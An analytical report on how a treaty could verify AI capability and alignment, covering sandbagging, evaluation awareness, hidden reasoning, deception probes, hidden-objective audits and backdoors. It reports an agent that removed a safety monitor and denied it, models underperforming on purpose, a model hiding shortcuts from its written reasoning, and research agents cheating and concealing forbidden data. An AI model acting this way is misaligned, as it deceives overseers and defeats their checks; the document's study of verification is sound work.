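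A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model weights scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9%, at lower cost, with software that kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories. When testers turned down the amount of reasoning, the same weights scored as low as 17.5% with the standard software.

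OpenAI had complained about this before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two similar changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to all customers were fair, but software built for the benchmark was not. That rule seems sensible for a leaderboard but is probably too generous to the developer for a treaty, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would build whatever software worked best. OpenAI was also arguing for the set-up that gave it the higher score, whereas a company facing a capability limit would argue for the one that gave it the lower score.

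Inspectors could allow for weak elicitation by objecting to scores well below the real limit. Suppose the treaty forbids scores above 50%. If better tools might add 12 points, inspectors would have to object at 38%. If they might add 37 points, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, inspectors would have to object at 13%, and the rule would forbid many harmless models.

### Underperforming on purpose

Everything so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can during testing. A developer who wants a low score could train a model to hide some of its ability, and a model that detected a test might underperform without anyone instructing it to. Researchers call both sandbagging.

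Inspectors might detect that a model is holding back from the pattern of its answers. A model that misses easy questions while getting hard ones right is suspicious even if its total score looks normal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used answers from 171 models to identify normal patterns on one benchmark, then instructed models to distort their answers. Checking answers against these patterns caught most models that held back on only some questions, but just 35% of those that held back evenly. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97%.

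These figures are good, but they come from an easy case. The models were following a written instruction instead of hidden training, and they were pretending to be more cautious about harmful requests rather than less capable. The pattern check wrongly flagged 10% of honest models. If inspectors tested 100 models and five were sandbagging, they would probably catch all five but also accuse at least nine or ten honest developers. Comparing a model's results with its earlier ones works only if the model was honest the first time.

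Detection worked much worse when people were trying to evade it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and asked another team to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five honest.

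In the same contest, training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The team still did badly because this training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. The result is more useful for a treaty, because an inspector enforcing a capability limit does not need that proof. If one example lifts a model over the limit, anyone with the weights and one example can do the same, and the treaty should probably treat the model as already over the limit.

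Training on examples from other tests did not restore the hidden abilities, so inspectors need a correct answer to the same kind of task on which the model is sandbagging. They may not have one for tasks that no person or permitted model can do, which are the tasks where the method matters most. Taylor and colleagues also warn that real sandbagging, which a model might arrive at through its own reasoning, could be harder to undo than the kind they had trained in.

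Inspectors with access to a model's internals have another option. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity as it answered, to make it resemble the activity of the same model answering honestly. In eleven models this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability, with no further training. (A figure above 100% means the adjusted model did slightly better than the honest one.) The largest of these models had 32 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a leading model. The method recovered only 44% in one model that other researchers had prepared, and it failed against one way of suppressing an ability. It also needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which a cheating developer has no reason to supply.

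### Confirming which model it is

Even with good elicitation, a test is useful only if the tested model is the one being deployed. To check this, inspectors can take a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights during the test and compare it with one from the machines that serve customers. Scher and Thiergart add that the code has to match as well, since the same weights can perform differently with different code, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Chips that run only code both sides have approved could make the comparison, once their security is good enough.

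Developers update their models often, and each update changes the fingerprint, so the parties would need a rule about which updates require a new test. Some updates clearly should require one. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its model Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The test result for the earlier version would have been outdated for the later one, even though both had the same name.

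Inspectors who cannot access a model's weights can compare its answers with earlier ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this over the internet with 500 chosen questions and correctly matched 13 of 14 models. Individual answers identify a model much better than its total score does. Among 134 models, a short test could not distinguish 41 pairs by ability, but even the most similar pair disagreed on 284 of about 5,000 questions. Matching answers show that a service still behaves like the model inspectors tested, which is slightly weaker than showing that it has the same weights.

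Re-running a sample of customers' questions, as in compute accounting, gives stronger evidence if inspectors use a sealed copy of the tested model. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, a sample of about 460 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

None of this helps with a model that the developer never submits. A company could pass every test with one model and use a stronger one in a data centre that inspectors do not know about. The only defence is to know where the chips are and what they are running, so verifying a capability limit requires most of the monitoring that a compute cap needs.

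### Broken, leaked and outgrown tests

Even if the right model is tested and performs as well as it can, the test may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix, and a program checks it with tests that the model cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and these faulty problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function name that the problem had not mentioned.

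The benchmark's problems also come from public code that developers use for training, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked had been trained on some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one problem and its official solution when given only the problem's reference number.

Tests that reject good work make a model look weaker than it is, so inspectors may approve a model they should have forbidden. Leaked answers make a model look stronger than it is, so inspectors may accuse an honest developer. A high score therefore proves an ability only if the model could not have memorised the answers. New questions reduce this risk. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. Memorisation may explain some of the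 difference, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so lax that unfinished work could pass.

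FrontierMath shows how fast a sound test can become too easy. On Tier 4, its hardest section, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in one run in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven that June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, but these changes cannot explain most of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to solve, GPT-5 Pro's six correct answers would have been only about a fifth of the remaining 29.

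Suppose negotiators in 2025 had set the limit at 50% on Tier 4, thinking that a model this good at mathematics might also be able to do dangerous research. By September 2026 the limit would have banned all five models for which OpenAI lists a score, since the lowest score is 73.2%. If the parties then decided that some of these models were acceptable, they would have to raise the limit, but Tier 4 has almost no room left above 97.6%. They would have to agree on a harder test while knowing roughly how each country's models would do on it.

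Tests of dangerous abilities are also becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models scored close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite, even with the lower token cap. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, but AISI thinks its tests are now too short to find where the models would start to fail, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

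Someone also has to keep the test questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, and five of them were among those 20, so the access does not seem to have helped much. A developer facing a capability limit could use such access to choose which problems its model fails. Treaty inspectors would therefore need questions that no developer had seen. But each government would want to check that the questions were fair, and it could then pass them on to its own companies.

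### Testing a model that already exists

Inspectors can count chips before a training run begins and monitor the run while it lasts. A test of the finished model comes after training, when the developer may already have copied the weights.

They could start earlier by testing the checkpoints that developers save during training. Tests of simple abilities can be quick. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they could estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions, which reduces the amount of testing by 97% to 99%. No such shortcut exists yet for the long tasks that matter most. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A checkpoint may also do poorly because the developer has not finished post-training, so a low score halfway through is weak evidence of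 what the final model can do.

The delay matters less if the treaty forbids only the use of a model. Testing after training is then early enough, provided that "use" includes use by the developer. Otherwise a company could use an untested model internally for AI research for months before submitting it for testing.

A passing result also goes out of date. People may find better instructions or build better tools for the same weights, and AISI points out that falling prices let more people afford larger token budgets. Inspectors would have to keep retesting models they had already approved. If one of those models later crossed the limit, its developer could stop offering it to customers but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

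### Between chips and goals

Capability is harder to verify than compute. Inspectors may overestimate or underestimate the compute used in a training run, but they can estimate the size of their error. A capability test shows only the minimum a model can do, so inspectors must guess how much better someone else could make it perform. They also need to know what the chips are running to be sure they have tested the right model.

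Capability is still much easier to verify than alignment, because inspectors can narrow the gap between what a model shows in tests and what it can do by giving it more time, better tools and a little training. If training on one example lets a model break into a network, the ability was already within easy reach, which is what the inspectors wanted to know. The same approach fails for goals. Training a model to behave well may change the disposition that inspectors are trying to measure, or only its behaviour, and they would have no reliable way to tell which.

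Rival governments can also agree on what counts as success in a capability test. For example, an engineer from each side can check the logs to see whether the model got into the test network. No event of that kind would convince both governments that a model's goals were acceptable.

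## Testing what a model is trying to do

An alignment clause has to describe the goals or conduct it requires, and rival states would have to write it together. Several companies and governments have published rules for how AI should behave, and these rules give some idea of what the states could agree on.

### Looking for a common text

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. This version sets out five values: models should do what people really intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide things for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes following relevant social and professional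 norms. An inspector could not apply either rule until the parties agreed which consequences count as harm and whose norms are relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that few people would object to any of the five values but that they often conflict.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the code's absolute limits, which neither users nor operators can override. Models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist authorised people who want to correct, modify or shut them down. They must also keep their reasoning visible and make sure that any AI system they delegate work to follows the same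 limits. Microsoft plans to use a revised version from 2027.

China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. A chatbot that explained the case for multi-party elections in China might break these rules. If it refused to explain that case, an American inspector might call it biased.

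The texts are closest on human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warns that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A joint clause could therefore read, "No party shall deploy a model that resists correction, modification or shutdown by the people its operator has authorised."

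This is much narrower than alignment because it leaves out what the authorised people want the model to do. A model that followed orders to help one party attack the other's power grid would comply. The parties would also have to define resistance. OpenAI wants its models to report disagreements with their overseers, so the parties should presumably allow a model to argue against a shutdown but not to hide a copy of its weights.

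Negotiators who wanted a broader clause would find disagreement even within the United States. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. Companies also revise their rules. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from a level that users cannot override to one they can. A treaty would need a fixed text, because otherwise a developer could make a model compliant by editing the definition.

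The parties would also need a pass mark. If a certificate required perfect conduct, OpenAI could not get one even under the Spec, which it wrote itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks by itself) removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

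### Behaviour in tests

Inspectors can put a model in a situation that tempts it to misbehave and watch what it does. For example, they can give the model edit access to a program and tell it that the program will shut it down in an hour.

Researchers already have usable measures of several kinds of misconduct. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covers ten kinds. Its definitions are narrow enough for an inspector to apply. Sycophancy means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Deception means stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. The other eight include making claims that a given source does not support, leaking personal information, and exploiting a flaw in the measure of success.

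Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce each of ten failures in models with two to seven billion weights. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, without seeing the test questions. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly carried over to Petri, an automated audit that tests the model in invented scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour.

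This is a good reply to the claim that alignment cannot be measured at all. A treaty could adopt only some of the ten definitions. Governments would probably agree sooner on whether a summary matches its source than on which requests are harmful or which answers are socially biased.

All ten describe conduct, though, and a model can behave well for different reasons. One model might tell the truth because it has learned to be honest, and another because it has learned that testers catch lies. Both would get the same score, but the second might lie when nobody was checking.

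Evaluation awareness makes such a situation a practical problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no new evidence of serious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think the results revealed much about its alignment. Apollo gave no formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card of February 2026 (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model released in October, covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

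Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a game may break a rule because it assumes nothing real is at stake. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation. Inspectors would have to use a test to check whether a model follows this sensible instruction, and the model might recognize that test too.

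### Three million clean trials

Suppose a model has passed every test so far. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Inspectors who want 95% confidence have to rule out every value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the result is easy to remember:

highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

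Inspectors can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 300 trials without a failure, but they need three million to rule out a rate above one in a million. At that rate, a service that answered a billion requests a day could still fail up to a thousand times a day, and for some failures, such as helping someone make a weapon, one might be too many.

At a dollar each, three million short conversations would cost an affordable $3 million. But some misconduct may appear only in long tasks, where a model has time to gain access to things and reasons to hide what it has done. A long task that uses 50 million tokens costs up to $2,500 at the price used earlier, so three million of them would cost up to $7.5 billion.

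The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose inspectors write 300 scenarios and run each 10,000 times. If the model's behavior depends mainly on the scenario, the repeats add little information, and the inspectors have something closer to 300 trials than three million. They can rule out only rates above about 1%.

The tests also have to resemble actual use. If one real request in a thousand is unlike anything in the tests, the model could fail on all of those requests and still pass every trial. Inspectors therefore could not guarantee an overall failure rate below one in a thousand, however many trials they ran.

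A model that recognises tests makes all of this worse. Assume that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, and otherwise fails at its normal rate. Only the trials that it mistakes for real use then count:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed if the model recognises no tests | If it recognises 90% of them | If it recognises 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
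| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million | 3 billion |

Inspectors would not know which column applied to them. They could count how often the model mentions being tested, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

### What the model writes to itself

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An inspector who reads it may find a plan to cheat that is not apparent from the answer. The chain of thought can be very informative, as long as nobody has trained the model to leave such plans out of it.

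Google saw this happen in a small training run that was not part of any product. The model could earn a good mark by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that satisfied the grader without doing the task properly. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

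Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs of cheating are a fair guide to their number. It mentioned 89 of them in its written reasoning and left out 11. By the end it was taking 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. An inspector who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a 10% fall in shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts.

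At the start of the run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten shortcuts, which is encouraging. But an inspector who saw only a finished model would not know whether its reasoning resembled the start of this run or the end. Google applied its penalty by accident, so a developer could give inspectors a false assurance without knowing it, and a developer who wanted a certificate could apply the same penalty on purpose.

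Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Microsoft's draft code requires models to show their reasoning. Inspectors could check that some reasoning is visible, but it would be much harder to check that nothing important is missing.

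### Looking inside

A model's weights and its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works, might reveal information that is missing from its output. One simple method uses a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the internal activity. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes to tell honest answers from deceptive ones in a model with 70 billion weights. When set to flag 1% of ordinary, honest conversation, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

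These figures are excellent for a laboratory but not good enough to certify that a model is honest. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would flag about 97 of the deceptive answers and 9,999 of the honest ones, or 10,096 in total. A completely honest model would get about 10,000 flags, give or take 100 by chance. Inspectors could not use the number of flags to tell the two models apart, and would have to investigate about 10,000 answers to find the 97 deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

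A probe also needs training examples in which the model is known to be lying, so it may miss kinds of lies that those examples don't include. A hostile developer with the same probe could train the model until the probe no longer detected its lies.

Evidence from inside the model may help with evaluation awareness. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appeared when it recognized a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An inspector with access to the weights could try the same thing, but it would be hard to show that the suppression had removed all of the model's awareness without damaging anything else.

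### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test these methods by giving a model a secret goal and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the program that graded its answers, even when users would not like the result, and not to reveal this. Of the four teams that looked for the goal, the three with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

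This is probably the best evidence so far that inspectors could discover a model's goals, but they would need as much access as the three successful teams. A government that refuses to let a rival copy its models would be very unlikely to hand over both the weights and the training data. The task was also easier because the researchers had planted the goal partly by training the model on documents that discussed it, which a team could find by searching the data for suspicious topics. If a goal arose by accident during training, the data might contain no such documents.

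All four teams received a model with a hidden goal, so the contest did not show how often they would wrongly report one in an honest model. Taylor and colleagues ran a sandbagging contest in which three of the five models were honest, and the investigators did worse than if they had called every model honest. The two deceptive models were hiding an ability rather than a goal, but the result is still discouraging. A treaty would need contests that include both honest and deceptive models, with the deceptive ones prepared by people who badly want to win.

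### Training history

Inspectors could also examine the developer's records of what data it trained the model on, which behaviour it rewarded, and what went wrong during training. These records would have shown Google's misplaced penalty at once.

Training logs could also show inspectors where to look more closely. In one set of experiments, a model learned to cheat on coding exercises, and its scores then worsened on six other measures of misalignment. The decline began around when it was cheating in more than 2% of its attempts. When the researchers penalised the cheating in a comparable run, those scores did not worsen. An inspector who saw a similar rate of cheating in a log would have good reason to test the model for other kinds of misconduct.

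Inspectors can check much of a model's training history by re-running parts of the training, as they would under a compute cap, but they can't check the other evidence this way. Re-running works less well for the later stages, when the model trains on its own attempts and developers do most of their work on its behavior.

Even complete and genuine training records show only what the developer rewarded. If a model gets good marks for helpful answers, it may have learned to help people or just to get good marks. The records would look the same in either case, and so would the model's behaviour whenever both aims lead to the same action.

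### Why a certificate ages

A certificate covers a model only as it was when tested. Further training can change the model's behavior, as the coding experiments show, so inspectors may have to repeat the tests after an update. Repeating some kinds of test is affordable. If a developer released an update every week, running three million one-dollar trials on each would cost $156 million a year.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. A model that could only write text when inspectors tested it may later get access to email, a bank account or the program that monitors it, and it has no record of good behaviour with any of these. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should use past conversations and stored memories to work out what a person wants, so the same weights may behave differently for two users.

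Teams of agents are a particularly difficult case. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group of 100, which alone would bring the average to at least $1,445.

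Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The second task was to recommend news articles that people would read, without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview's teams scored only 3 points below its single agents on safety, the smallest gap of any model. Inspectors could not have predicted either gap by testing a single agent, and they could have inferred little about the hospital task from a team's good result on the news task.

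The teams did worse largely because responsibility was spread among their members. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the hospital task, but they explained the gap less well in the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements, and gave one programmer the authority to change anything that threatened those requirements. This was a fairly reliable remedy, bringing the hospital teams back to about the level of a single agent. Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably help.

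The remedy would also complicate a treaty, because a single settings file can define such a team, including its roles and instructions. An operator could pass an inspection with a safety lead in the team and delete that role the next day without changing the fingerprint of the weights. A certificate would therefore have to specify the instructions, tools and number of agents as well as the model, and inspectors would have to check all of them in use.

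The study covers only Anthropic's models and uses a single agent's behavior as its comparison, which is not necessarily what a doctor or a government would want. Two states might disagree about how much to spend on catching one more case of sepsis.

A certificate can also become outdated as models grow more capable, if it was granted partly because of the model's weaknesses. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk relied partly on the claim that its model was weak at deception in complex tasks and had limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations. This was reasonable for that model, but a safety case for a more capable successor could not simply repeat it.

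### How fast the methods are improving

AI systems now do some of the work of improving alignment. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven cases the AI agents found a better method, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching at about $4 an hour per agent. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt before making the next, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck.

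In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. The researchers warn that the result does not extend to alignment as a whole.

In this work, the agents' improvements generalised when they had to satisfy several different benchmarks at once, but not when they tried to raise their score on only one. A treaty body could apply this to inspections by publishing several tests for each kind of misconduct and keeping another secret, which would make it harder for developers to pass by training their models specifically for the tests.

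The agents also displayed the problem they were working on. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden benchmark data. Nobody knows how many more runs involved cheating that went undetected.

Faster progress of this kind will probably produce better-behaved models, but it helps verification less directly. A developer can make a model safer without being able to prove it to a suspicious rival, just as a country can destroy its biological weapons and still fail to convince anyone that it has.

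### Hard now, or hard in principle

Some of the obstacles exist only because the science is young. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, and researchers can build probes that work on more kinds of deception. Evidence of real progress would be a series of audits in which investigators found most of the goals that a determined opponent had hidden and rarely accused an honest model, and nothing known today rules out such a result.

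Exhaustive testing will never be possible. If a model distinguishes 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens. Inspectors can test only a negligible fraction of them, so they need some reason to think the model would behave similarly on the rest. Understanding how the model works internally could provide one. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can determine the behaviour of every possible program, but people may still be able to verify a particular model, especially one designed to make that easier.

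The more serious theoretical result is about deceptive developers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a developer can hide a trigger that changes a model's answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding an input that sets off the trigger. For certain simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights and training data could not detect it. Nobody has proved this second result for large language models. It also depends on the developer choosing the random numbers used in training, which inspectors could prevent by supervising the run. Their confidence in the model's goals would then depend partly on their control of the chips.

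Better science would not settle what goals a model should have. Two governments could know exactly how a model would answer every question about Taiwan and still disagree about whether it was aligned. The narrow clause on shutdown would be easier to agree on, since neither government would gain from a model that nobody could switch off, but they would still have to find out whether the model would resist shutdown.

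## Checking what developers do instead of what models want

A treaty can address the danger of bad goals without certifying any model's goals. It can require developers to run certain tests, guard the weights, report accidents, or stop until an international body has approved their safety case. Inspectors then check the developers' conduct, which leaves records and witnesses. Martin and Kelly (2026) take this approach in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article in the online journal Just Security. They argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

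Some rules of this kind already exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have independent evaluators test their models.

### Three duties and their records

Suppose a treaty obliges developers to run an agreed set of tests before they use a new model. The treaty sets no maximum score, so a developer complies by running the tests properly and handing over the results. Inspectors need the fingerprint of the weights, the settings and the full transcripts. They also need a record of every attempt, because a dishonest developer would otherwise repeat a test until the model passed and submit only that result. A model that passes a test of good behaviour only one time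 in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

Compute accounting would not expose the discarded attempts. For a model with a trillion weights, 500 attempts of 50 million tokens each take roughly 36,000 chip-hours, or about 20 minutes in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to register each attempt before it began, and inspectors would depend on staff to report any unregistered ones.

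A duty to secure the weights requires lists of every copy and of everyone who can read one, and logs of who did. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few secure data centres and watching them closely. Inspectors could also limit how fast data can leave. A trillion-weight model of two terabytes would take 23 days to pass through a line that carries one megabyte a second. That line could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a modest service. A site with a hundred times the traffic would need a line that could leak the weights in under six hours, so inspectors there would have to examine what was leaving as well as how much. If they missed a theft, they might learn of it only when the model turned up elsewhere.

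Incident reports are harder to check, because a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have failed to report them. Inspectors need the logs of what AI agents did, the alerts from the programs that monitor them, and the company's internal records of how it responded to each alert. They can look for incidents in a random sample of the logs. If they find 20 and the company had reported 10 of them, it is probably reporting about half, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

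The parties also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires some reports, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two cases that show how this duty can fail. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, and has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty may have contributed. A treaty between rivals would give its parties more reason to exploit such uncertainty.

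### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In a paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues, an American, Chinese and European team, distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. To verify incident reports through oversight, for example, people with access could read the logs and question staff. With proof, the developer could supply evidence that an outsider can check by calculation, such as a cryptographic seal that would break if anyone deleted an entry. With infrastructure, the recording could be built into the equipment, for instance through network taps or chips that run only approved software.

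Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary. A seal shows that nobody has altered the log, but not that anyone made the right entry. Equipment can make the entry automatically but cannot determine whether an event was serious enough to report. A human auditor can judge that, but has time to read only a tiny part of the log.

Proof appeals to governments that do not want foreign auditors reading their companies' files. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights or data. The outsider still has to trust the machine that produced the record. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity.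 Until chips are more secure, a treaty based on conduct would probably depend mostly on people.

### Waiting for an approved safety case

The most demanding duty is to halt until an international body has approved a safety case. Scher and Thiergart describe in an appendix how this would work. The developer submits a plan covering the model's design, training data, tests during training, filters on the finished model's output, and permitted uses, which the body approves or rejects. Inspectors must confirm that the developer waits for approval and follows the plan.

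A developer might depart from an approved plan because following it is difficult or expensive, or because it rules out something lucrative. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, the safety case covers only the model's use for AI research, so the company is not allowed to use it to run a pharmaceutical business.

Inspectors could re-run parts of the training to confirm that it matched the plan, and run the tests on secure hardware. They could use a tamper-proof log to check whether the developer had carried out the experiments that its argument relied on. Filters are useful only if every copy of the model runs behind them, so checking them depends on the weights staying in a few known places. Inspectors would also have to establish that nobody was developing AI without a safety case, which again requires counting chips and checking their use. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors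 would have to read the developer's code themselves if governments needed the system before the technology was ready.

Whether all this avoids the question of goals depends on what the safety case argues. Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- **Control:** safeguards around the model would stop it from causing one.
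- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause one but will behave well.
- **Deference:** other AI systems, which are themselves trustworthy, judge the model to be safe.

The approving body could accept a case based on inability or control without knowing the model's goals. It would need capability tests to show inability, and evidence that the safeguards work even if the model tries to get past them to show control. Arguments based on trustworthiness or deference would raise all the difficulties of an alignment certificate. A treaty could refuse to accept them, but inability arguments fail and control becomes harder as models improve. The most capable models might then never be approved, which some governments would regard as a good result.

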